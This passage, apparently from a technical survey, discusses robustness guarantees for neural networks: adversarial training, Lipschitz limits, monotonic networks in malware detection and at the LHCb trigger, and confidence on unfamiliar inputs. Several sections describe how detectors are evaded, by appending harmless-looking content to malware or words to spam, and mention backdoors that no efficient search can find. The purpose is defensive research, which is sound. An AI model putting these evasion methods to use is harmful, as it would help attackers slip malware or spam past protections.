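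More steps make this kind of collapse less likely but require more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the common ten-step version takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. Even with more steps, as Brau and colleagues point out, an attack that misses the true maximum underestimates the worst-case loss, so training minimises a number that may be too low.

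### The comparison on ImageNet

For years researchers regarded the gradient penalty as much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues retested it on a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, and compared it with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. They measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, at three limits on the change in each colour value.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
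|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Although the penalised network was trained without attacked pictures, its accuracy under attack at the largest limit was 92% of the other network's. A heavier penalty raised its accuracy under attack to 52.5% but lowered its clean accuracy to about 76%.

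Earlier attempts probably failed because of the activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty, its accuracy under attack was 6.8% with ReLU and 30.0% with GELU, a smooth alternative. Clean accuracy also collapsed with ReLU, to 16.9%. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps from one piece to the next, so a penalty on that gradient is hard to reduce with small changes to the weights. Adversarial training gave similar accuracy under attack with both functions, 31.6% for ReLU and 32.6% for GELU.

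The penalty also reduced curvature, although it doesn't penalize curvature directly. The average curvature of the loss at the test pictures was around a million in the ordinary network and below 1 in both robust ones. Departures from local linearity were about 200 times smaller with the penalty than without it, and smaller still after adversarial training. This is part of why the penalty works so much better than the ReLU example would suggest. A smooth architecture trained to be flat at over a million pictures tends to be fairly flat around them too, although this isn't guaranteed.

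A method that shrinks gradients might only be hiding them from attacks, so the researchers checked for this. The penalised network kept 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, but 54% when the same attack targeted it directly. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks changed the result by 0.02 points, and AutoAttack also includes a search that uses no gradients. The 51.6% is therefore probably close to the network's true accuracy under attack for changes of this size. With larger changes, accuracy falls smoothly towards zero for both networks.

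Another experiment complicates the idea that small gradients are what matter. The team trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each picture, without directly penalizing their size. Its accuracy under attack was 35.0%, well below the other two but far above zero.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The most heavily studied test allows each colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture to change by up to 8/255, or 0.031. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the Euclidean distance from the original picture is 1.74, about 12 times the radius at which researchers usually report certified accuracy. Attack tests therefore cover a much larger neighbourhood than certificates do, but they don't prove that the network is robust within it.

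In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained a large network on 500 million images, most of them generated, and reached 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% on clean images. The record has risen little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, and lists MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.3%. MeanSparse modifies Bartoldson and colleagues' network by replacing activations close to their average with that average. This operation has no gradient where it acts, so the extra 1.6 points depend more than the rest of the score on how well the attacks handle hidden gradients.

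Robust models still lose accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.9 percentage points across the 41 models on this test for which there is a published result for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks, varying their size and the amount and quality of generated data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. Getting near that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any network they trained, and a better training method could follow a different curve.

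The team attributes the plateau to some attacked pictures no longer matching their labels. Three members looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of those, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network.

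The judgments of three members of the research team are weak evidence for a precise ceiling. But if their classification is roughly right, a person would also have changed their answer in more than a quarter of the network's apparent failures. Without the invalid pictures, the network scores 79.5% and people score an estimated 96.5%, so a gap of 17 points remains after a decade of work, even on small pictures in ten classes.

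### How steep ordinary networks are

Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the steepness of networks trained without a smoothness penalty. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ was the steepest slope found at any training example, and their upper bound was the usual one, the product of the layers' constants. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

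They argue that the lower bound is much closer to how the network behaves on realistic inputs. In a small problem with two input numbers, they could check the slope at a million points covering the whole region. The steepest slope was 144, while the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389. The slope was steepest along the decision boundary, which runs close to the training examples. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they blended the pictures where the slope was steepest, and the slopes at the blends were less than twice those at the original pictures.

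Training makes networks much steeper. In a fully connected network with 256 units per layer, the lower bound on steepness grew to 63 times its starting value, and in one with 65,536 units it grew to 40 times. Among image networks trained on CIFAR-100, steepness rose with width until the number of parameters roughly matched the number of training examples, then fell as the networks grew wider. The error on test pictures rose and fell with steepness. The fall in steepness fits the direction of Bubeck and Sellke's law, in which extra parameters allow a smoother fit, and ordinary training produced these smoother fits without a smoothness penalty.

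Khromov and Singh also measured slopes at adversarial examples and, for a small artificial dataset, at out-of-distribution inputs. Including these points raised the lower bound on the network's maximum slope only slightly. This is mildly reassuring about unfamiliar inputs, but a narrow steep region can still lie between sampled points.

A single number for steepness also doesn't show how the output varies over longer distances. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) gives the example of tanh. Its slope reaches 1 at zero, so its Lipschitz constant would permit a change of 200 between inputs of −100 and 100, but the actual change is never more than 2. The paper instead records, for each distance $t$, the largest difference in output between any two data points at most $t$ apart. This measure needs no access to the network's weights and can reveal, for example, that a network varies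 more at some distances than the data do. Like the lower bound on $L$, it can miss larger changes between the samples.

### Controllers trained to act smoothly

Neural controllers for robots often send commands that jitter rapidly, because training rewards them for following the target and charges nothing for shaking on the way. Mysore and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a method called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). It adds two penalties to the training objective. If $\pi(s)$ is the controller's action in state $s$, they are

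$$\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|\pi(s) - \pi(\tilde{s})\|,$$

where $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are consecutive states and $\tilde{s}$ is a copy of $s$ with a little random noise. The first discourages abrupt changes from one moment to the next. The second discourages different reactions to nearly identical sensor readings.

The benefits of the penalties carried over from simulated training to a real quadrotor drone, where they removed most of the high-frequency jitter from the motor commands and cut power consumption by almost 80%. But both penalties apply only to states that came up in training and to random points close to them. If the simulated drone never tumbled upside down in a strong wind, training did not penalize an abrupt change of command there. A successful flight tests only the states that the drone passes through, and CAPS provides no bound on $L$ that would extend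 the result to other states.

### What an attack can establish

One successful attack refutes a claim that a decision is stable, and anyone can check it by running the network on the altered picture. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, since a better search might succeed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network classified 51.3% of pictures correctly under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack, so about nine pictures in every hundred had seemed safe only because the first attack was too weak.

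Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change, while certified accuracy at the same distance is a lower bound. For most adversarially trained networks, the only practical lower bound is close to zero. The reason to think the true share is near the upper bound is that many people have spent years trying to break these networks and have lowered the figures only slightly. This is reasonable evidence about accidental flaws but weaker evidence about deliberately hidden backdoors, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient search can find some of these without the key.

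The search also covers only the changes that the test permits. If each colour value can change by at most 0.031, AutoAttack cannot paste a white square onto a dark picture, brighten the whole picture by 0.1 or replace it with a foggy street.

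## Monotonic networks

A limit on $L$ guarantees less the further an input lies from the data. Monotonicity's guarantee holds at any distance, but only for inputs that differ from known ones in a consistent direction. It suits a network that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. If two applicants differ only in their number of past bankruptcies, the one with more should never get the lower risk score, even if nobody in the training data had gone bankrupt so often. The developer can reverse the sign of inputs that should lower the risk, such as income, so it is enough to consider scores that rise with their inputs.

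### Two constructions

The simplest way to build a monotonic network is to allow only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations. Raising an input then cannot lower the value of any unit in the first layer. The same holds for each later layer, so the output cannot fall either. During training, the developer can keep the weights non-negative by resetting any negative weight to zero after each update, or by computing each weight as the square of an unrestricted number.

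With ReLU activations, such a network can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input rises (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*). It could not represent a risk that climbs with the first few bankruptcies and then levels off. Activations that flatten at both ends, such as the sigmoid, avoid this problem, but they make the network harder to train and keep its score within fixed limits, so it cannot continue a rising trend beyond the data. Sartor and colleagues prove that the network can fit the data without sigmoids. If layers alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, which keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero, three hidden layers can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points.

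Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, leave the signs of the weights free. They start with a network $g$ whose slope in each input always lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. They then add $\lambda$ times every input in a chosen set $S$:

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i.$$

For any chosen input,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + \lambda \;\ge\; -\lambda + \lambda = 0,$$

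so the score never falls as that input rises. The inputs outside $S$ can still push the score either way.

To limit the slopes of $g$, Kitouni and colleagues rescale the weights during training so that the absolute weights leaving each unit never add up to more than a set amount. This limits the slope in each input separately, which matters because $f$ sometimes has to be flat in two inputs at once. For that, $g$ needs a slope of $-\lambda$ in both, which gives its gradient a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{2}\lambda$. A Euclidean limit of $\lambda$ would make this impossible. $g$ must also be able to reach its full permitted slope, so Kitouni and colleagues use the sorting activations that Anil and colleagues studied.

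*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) tested the construction on several public datasets. One task was to predict loan defaults from 28 inputs, five of which should affect the risk in a known direction. The new network was right 65.4% of the time with 753 parameters, compared with 65.2% and 8,502 parameters for the best earlier monotonic network in the comparison.

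The method behind that earlier network penalises negative slopes at randomly chosen points during training, then checks whether the finished network is monotonic. If it isn't, the developer trains it again with a heavier penalty. Wurm shows that this check is in general as hard as checking robustness, so it can take very long. Many developers use only the penalty and apply it at the training examples. Sartor and colleagues point out that this enforces monotonicity only on inputs like those examples, so monotonicity may fail on unfamiliar inputs, where a guarantee would be most useful.

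Nolte and colleagues compared unconstrained and monotonic networks in a one-dimensional experiment. The true function rises, but noise in the training examples can make it seem to fall. The unconstrained networks, trained from ten random starting points, behaved erratically outside the range of the examples. The monotonic networks' outputs never decreased there, regardless of the trend in the examples at the edge.

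### A guarantee at any distance

Suppose a network is monotonic in every input, and an input $x$ lies between two others, $a$ and $b$, in every coordinate. Then its score lies between theirs:

$$a \le x \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(a) \le f(x) \le f(b).$$

This holds because we can turn $a$ into $x$ by raising one coordinate at a time. No step lowers the score, so $f(x)$ is at least $f(a)$. We can turn $x$ into $b$ the same way, so $f(x)$ is at most $f(b)$.

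For example, suppose a monotonic network uses only bankruptcies and debt. It gives a risk of 0.3 to applicant $a$, who has one bankruptcy and debts of 20% of income, and 0.6 to applicant $b$, who has nine bankruptcies and debts of 80%. An applicant with five bankruptcies and debts of 50% must then get a risk between 0.3 and 0.6, however far apart $a$ and $b$ are, and even if the training data contained nobody remotely similar.

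In the earlier example, the score was 0.5 at the input 1, and a limit of $L = 1$ let it be anything from −8.5 to 9.5 at the input 10. If the score is also monotonic, it must be at least 0.5 at the input 10. At the input 1,000, the limit on $L$ alone would allow a score as low as −998.5, but monotonicity still guarantees at least 0.5.

Monotonicity can also make an otherwise impossible search for triggers easy. Running the network at two corners of a box, one with every input at its lowest value and one with every input at its highest, bounds the score on every input in the box. If the score for an unwanted action is below its threshold at the highest corner, the box contains no trigger, however narrow. By contrast, the grid of tests described earlier, which relied only on a limit on $L$, had $10^{3072}$ points for 3,072 inputs.

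Monotonicity also limits how often a decision can change. If a system acts when the network's score passes a threshold, its decision can change at most once as long as no input falls.

### Where the guarantee stops

A monotonic score can still rise abruptly. Sartor and colleagues combine one ReLU and one mirrored ReLU into a step that rises from 0 on the left to 1 on the right over a width of $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a weight. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the whole rise happens within 0.001. The scores at two ordered inputs $a$ and $b$ do limit the total rise between them. If they are 0.3 and 0.6, all the rises on the way from $a$ to $b$ add up to 0.3. But a tiny change of input might cause that entire rise, and if the decision threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the same tiny change would also change the decision.

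The construction of Kitouni and colleagues also limits the slope of $f$ to at most $2\lambda$ in the chosen inputs and $\lambda$ in the others. It therefore gives one guarantee for small changes and another for large changes in a consistent direction.

A more serious difficulty is that most pairs of inputs are not comparable. One applicant may have more bankruptcies but less debt than another, and monotonicity then implies nothing about which should get the higher score. Suppose two points are drawn at random and their $d$ coordinates are independent. In each coordinate, either point is equally likely to be higher, and the points are comparable only if the same one is higher every time. The chance of that is

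$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d = 2^{1-d},$$

which is 50% for two coordinates but only about 0.2% for ten.

Having many training examples helps less as the number of coordinates grows. With a million examples and ten independent coordinates, a new input is above nearly 1,000 examples on average. With 30 coordinates, fewer than one new input in a thousand is above any example. Real coordinates are often related, which makes comparable pairs more common. Each coordinate outside the chosen set makes them rarer, because the bracket then requires $a$, $x$ and $b$ to have exactly the same value there.

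The true relation between input and output also has to be monotonic. A patient is at risk with a very high or a very low body temperature, so a network that is monotonic in temperature must get one of these cases wrong. The developer can fix this by using the distance from normal temperature as the input. No similar fix exists for photographs, because a brighter pixel is not generally evidence for a cat.

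Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried non-negative weights in the last layers of image classifiers. They had to replace softmax, the usual step that turns scores into probabilities, because it lets an attacker make "cat" less likely by raising the score for another class. On CIFAR-10, the constraint reduced accuracy on clean images by less than a percentage point and made it harder for some attacks to produce confident errors. But Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks, including PGD, defeat it.

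### Malware detectors

Malware detection suits monotonic networks much better, because attackers usually change a program in a predictable direction. Altering or removing code can break the program, but adding unused content is easy. An attacker can therefore fill a malicious file with material common in harmless software until the detector classifies it as harmless. Few people have a reason to make a harmless file look malicious, so the detector mainly needs protection against malicious files made to look harmless.

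Fleshman and colleagues tested two kinds of malware detector, trained on 2 million files and tested on 80,000. The simpler one adds up a weight for each six-byte string it finds in a file and reports malware if the total passes a threshold. In the ordinary version, strings typical of harmless software have negative weights. An attacker who knew the weights could get any malicious file past the detector by appending the 41 most harmless-looking strings. When the weights have to be non-negative, training pushes the weights of those strings to zero, and adding content cannot lower the total.

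The other detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads up to 2.1 million raw bytes. Fleshman and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 malicious files, appending an unused section to each and using the gradient to choose the section's contents. They also tested spam filters on emails from 2006 and 2007, appending the words most typical of legitimate mail. In the table, the detection rate is the share of malware or spam caught without an attack.

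| Detector | Weights | Accuracy | Detection rate | Evasion by adding content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Any | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv | Non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte strings | Any | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Six-byte strings | Non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | Any | 96.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 0% |
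| Spam filter, 2007 | Any | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Spam filter, 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 0% |

Adding seven words got any spam message past the ordinary 2006 filter, and four were enough in 2007. The constrained detectors miss more malware and spam than ordinary ones when nobody is trying to evade them, because they ignore all evidence that a file or message is harmless. Their threshold therefore has to be high enough to avoid flagging legitimate files with some suspicious features, so malware with few such features also stays below it.

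The 0.6% for MalConv should have been zero if the network had been monotonic under added content. Fleshman and colleagues traced these evasions to padding. MalConv extends every file to the same length with a special end-of-file value. Malicious files in the training set were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. An added section replaces some of the padding, which lowers the file's malware score. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. They suggest fixing this by forcing the padding to be represented by zeros.

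According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), several studies showed that attackers could still evade the non-negative MalConv by appending content. The paper attributes this to MalConv's first step, which looks up each byte in a table and replaces it with eight learned numbers. A byte with a higher value need not get higher numbers, so the network is not monotonic in the bytes even if every weight after the table is non-negative. A proof of monotonicity is useful only if the attacker's change raises the inputs the proof covers, and appending content did not do that in MalConv. *Mal2GCN* applies non-negative weights to a different kind of network, for which it claims a guarantee against harmless-looking code that an attacker injects into a program's functions.

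Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, therefore first worked out which changes are easy for an attacker to make. Of 13 categories of input used in earlier work, they kept the eight in which attackers could easily change the inputs in at most one direction. They used boosted decision trees instead of a neural network, but monotonicity gives the same guarantee for both. Their data covered 1.1 million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014.

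Some of these inputs needed recoding. An attacker can easily strip a digital signature from a file but has trouble getting a trusted company to sign malware. The detector therefore has one input for each trusted signer, which is 1 if that company has *not* signed the file. Similarly, a program can open extra files to confuse a detector but may need all the files it already opens, so "opens at least 32 files" is a safe input. The detector doesn't use network addresses because attackers can change them at will.

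They trained the detectors on past scans and tested them on the next 40,000, repeating this at five dates. The monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary detector with all the inputs caught 74.6%, with false alarms on 0.9%. Some of the 13-point loss may come from the missing inputs rather than monotonicity, since the experiment changed both at once. The researchers did not attack the detector, so the case for its security rests on the mathematics and on their judgement of what attackers find difficult.

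A system can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and raising an alarm if either one does. In one test, this combination caught 73% of the malware, with false alarms on 1.1% of harmless programs. The monotonic detector caught 56% of the malware, and the easy changes cannot hide any of those programs. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker could still hide those programs.

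The monotonic detector became less accurate over time. Trained on scans from before 22 March 2013, it caught 57% of malware in the scans immediately after that date, but 44% in scans from June 2014. Its false alarms rose from 1.0% to 4.6% over the same period. The ordinary detector also got worse, from 68% to 47%. New malware may not be an old program with something added, in which case no known example sets a lower limit on its score. The guarantee also does not stop an attacker from rewriting the malicious part of a program or packing the program, which means compressing or encrypting all of it so that a scanner cannot read its contents. Fleshman and colleagues did not study packing, while Incer and colleagues count the use of a packer as suspicious in itself.

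Microsoft added monotonic detectors to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues as the inspiration. Microsoft says they run alongside its ordinary detectors and catch less malware overall. One of them blocks malware that no other detector catches on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft also describes criminals who impersonate legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates. This weakens the assumption that signatures are hard to get, although Incer and colleagues had limited their list to well-known signers with no malicious programs in the training data. Microsoft's monotonic detectors ignore certificates.

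*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a network that processes the log of a program's actions while it runs. Each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it, so a malicious program cannot cancel an alarm by acting harmlessly afterwards. But a harmless program's score can't fall either, however long it runs, so the threshold has to allow for long logs.

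### The particle filter at LHCb

LHCb is an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Its detector records about 30 million proton collisions a second, but the experiment can store only about 100,000 of them. Software called the trigger selects which to keep, and the rest are permanently lost. Physicists train the trigger on simulated collisions, which cannot include particles that nobody has discovered yet.

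One of the trigger's main tasks is to find particles containing a beauty or charm quark. These typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, and the particles they decay into have high momentum perpendicular to the beam. The physicists would also like to keep anything that travels unusually far, since it might be a new kind of particle. But when Kitouni and colleagues trained an unconstrained network on simulated collisions, it learned to reject them, because very long distances in the simulation came more often from uninteresting events, such as particles striking the detector material, than from beauty and charm.

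The developers therefore made the network monotonic in momentum and in a measure of displacement from the collision point. In a simplified version with two inputs, the share of genuine decays it kept was nearly constant for all lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while the unconstrained network kept a smaller share as lifetimes grew. The constraint lowered the overall share kept by a few percent. The developers deliberately used it to override the training data in a region where they trusted their own priorities more.

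Several accounts confirm that the LHCb experiment uses such networks. In 2021, Kitouni and colleagues wrote that LHCb was considering one for the collider's third data-taking period. Nolte and colleagues reported that it was selecting real data in 2022, at about 40 terabits per second. Williams's 2023 talk, *Robust & Monotonic Neural Networks for Particle Physics & Beyond*, described the networks as adopted for LHCb's primary selections. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) lists a monotonic network as the final step in selecting beauty decays and reports that it performs better than the decision trees used in the previous period.

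In the working system, the guarantee that more extreme events are kept covers only some of each network's inputs. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) lists the inputs for two networks in the trigger's second stage. The network for pairs of particles is monotonic in four of its nine inputs, and the one for groups of three is monotonic in seven of 17. Both use the distance a particle flew before decaying, but neither is monotonic in it. If a network keeps one candidate, it is guaranteed to keep another with higher values of the constrained inputs only if all the remaining inputs are the same.

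In practice they rarely are. Delaney and colleagues tested the first network on a simulated decay left out of the training data. It kept more of the decays with long flight distances than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. At the longest distances, though, the share it kept fell again, because some of the unconstrained inputs looked more like background there. The software also replaces any input more than five standard deviations from its mean with the value at that limit, so moving an input further past the limit doesn't change the score. A set of simple cuts discards many candidates before they reach the network.

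More recently, LHCb has added networks that identify muons and electrons in the first stage of the trigger. Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* that these are in use, although the performance figures come from simulation. The networks are tiny, with five layers of ten units for muons and four layers of twelve for electrons, and rely on a limit on $L$. The researchers removed the most extreme candidates from the training data, but unlike the second-stage networks, the working system does not cut off extreme inputs. The networks can therefore receive values outside their training range, where the limit on $L$ guarantees less.

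## Behaviour far from the training data

Outside the training range, a limit on the Lipschitz constant $L$ allows any score within the McShane–Whitney bounds. But a network's architecture and training method determine much of what it computes far from the data, and developers can change both.

### Straight lines and growing confidence

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight path away from the origin therefore crosses finitely many regions before it enters one it never leaves, where every score changes at a constant rate along the path.

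In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out how this affects a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the highest-scoring class. For example, a network with one input $x$ might compute, beyond its last bend, $0.5x + 1$ for "cat" and $0.3x + 2$ for "dog". The cat score leads by $d = 0.2x - 1$, and softmax turns a lead of $d$ into a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-d})$. The probability of "cat" is therefore 50% at $x = 5$, 73% at 10, 95% at 20 and 99.99% at 50. Confidence approaches 100% as $x$ grows, even if no training example was near 50.

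As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, a ReLU classifier's confidence provably approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have identical slopes within a linear region. An ordinarily trained network seems very unlikely to break that condition. Dividing all the scores by a temperature only moves the effect further out, since a lead between the top two scores that grows a hundred times more slowly reaches the same size a hundred times further away. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ doesn't prevent the effect either. The sorting and absolute-value activations used in Lipschitz networks are also piecewise linear, so the lead still grows without limit, but more slowly.

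The same geometry does rule out endless changes in the decision along any ray. The highest of $K$ straight lines can change at most $K - 1$ times, so the decision eventually settles on one class. That class may be wrong, though, and a system that abstains only when confidence is low would accept it.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because their colour values can't go above 1 and so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

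You can't tell from the number of regions how far out the last bend lies. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that training tends to put the last bend close to the data. Its theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that are infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. The slope along a ray from the origin differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by the distance $t$ from the origin. In experiments with real networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

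Such a network can extrapolate correctly only where the true function is also nearly straight along each ray. Suppose it learns $x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1 and then continues with the slope it had at the edge, which is 2. At $x = 10$ it predicts 19 instead of 100. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions, but only if the training examples surrounded the origin. Errors were much larger when some inputs were positive in every training example, or when one input never varied. Xu and colleagues compare such limited training data to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

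Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Those with tanh activations extrapolated tanh functions well when the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. Developers can also build the nonlinear part of a task into the architecture. To find shortest paths through a road map, an algorithm repeatedly adds a road's length to the distance already travelled and keeps the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained parts only have to learn addition. Xu and colleagues found that such networks could handle larger maps and longer roads than those in the training data. This works when the developer already knows the form of the right answer.

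### Drift towards a constant

An unfamiliar photograph differs in content from the training photographs, but its colour values still lie between 0 and 1, so they are usually no larger overall. For inputs like this, Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that predictions often drift towards a constant, which is roughly the best prediction that ignores the input. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, that means giving each class a probability of 10%, its share of the training data.

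They trained networks on eight datasets with three different losses. Most were image networks, and one was a language network trained on Amazon reviews. The test sets included corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions came, on average, to the constant.

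Kang and colleagues propose an explanation based on the weight matrices, which after training respond strongly to only a few directions. Familiar inputs produce internal values mostly along those directions, while unfamiliar inputs produce values that lie partly outside them and shrink from layer to layer. Near the output, mainly the biases remain, which are the fixed numbers that each layer adds. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone, it was close to the best constant prediction.

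A single network can produce shrinking outputs on strange inputs of ordinary size and growing confidence on very large inputs. Kang and colleagues' theorem about shrinking outputs concerns ReLU networks without biases and inputs of length at most 1. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so if a strange picture of length 1 gets a score of 0.01, the same picture scaled up to length 1,000 gets a score of 10.

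Predictions are not guaranteed to drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant, and its internal values grew instead of shrinking. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, predictions drifted toward the constant when the faces were blurred. When the faces were speckled with noise, the network predicted higher and higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. The evidence for the drift also consists of averages over whole test sets, which can hide individual exceptions. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network got wrong. Wrong answers tend to be less confident, so this probably made the drift look stronger.

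Where the drift does occur, a developer can put it to use by choosing the loss so that the constant is a cautious action. Suppose a system earns 1 for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

on average. A network trained to predict the reward of each action therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. An ordinary classifier drifts towards equal probabilities for the classes and still picks one. On four image datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor abstained more often as the pictures became stranger and earned considerably more on them. Kang and colleagues say that better methods of abstaining probably exist.

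### Provably low confidence

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with an older design, the radial basis function network, which has low confidence far from the data by construction. Each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples $x_l$, and a bump's height at $x$ is $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$. Far from every example all the bumps have faded, all the scores are close to 0, and so all the classes are equally likely. With $K$ classes, each probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest example satisfies

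$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the classes' weights differ. For ten classes with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 100$, every class gets between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond about 2.6.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, carry this property over to modern classifiers. Their system, CCU, adds two simple density models, each a sum of Gaussian bumps. One, $p_{\text{in}}$, describes the training pictures, and the other, $p_{\text{out}}$, describes a vast collection of other pictures. If the classifier gives class $y$ the probability $q(y)$ and there are $M$ classes, the combined system reports

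$$\frac{q(y)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Training keeps every bump in $p_{\text{out}}$ wider than every bump in $p_{\text{in}}$, so far from the data $p_{\text{out}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$ and the reported confidence approaches $1/M$. Suppose the input is a single number, there are ten classes, and each density has one bump centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for $p_{\text{in}}$ and 2 for $p_{\text{out}}$. Even if the classifier is always 100% certain, the reported confidence is 70% at 0, 16% at a distance of 3 and 10.0% at a distance of 6.

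The formula also gives an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around any chosen input. For CIFAR-10, Meinke and Hein took 200 pictures of random noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 11%. They then searched these balls for noise that would make CCU or other systems confident. One of the other systems, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on unrelated pictures. ACET, from Hein and colleagues, also does this for attacked versions of those pictures. In the table, separation is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 picture gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. An attack succeeds if it raises confidence above the median for real CIFAR-10 pictures.

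| System | Test error | Separation from plain noise | Separation from CIFAR-100 pictures | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 5.6% | 96.8% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Average of five networks | 6.7% | 96.6% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 100% |
| ACET | 6.1% | 100% | 86.9% | 0% |
| CCU | 5.8% | 100% | 94.2% | 0% |

Outlier exposure detects plain noise almost perfectly, but a search near each noise image always found one that it failed to detect. ACET largely withstood the same search, although it has no proven guarantee, and 3.5% of the attacks on it succeeded on CIFAR-100.

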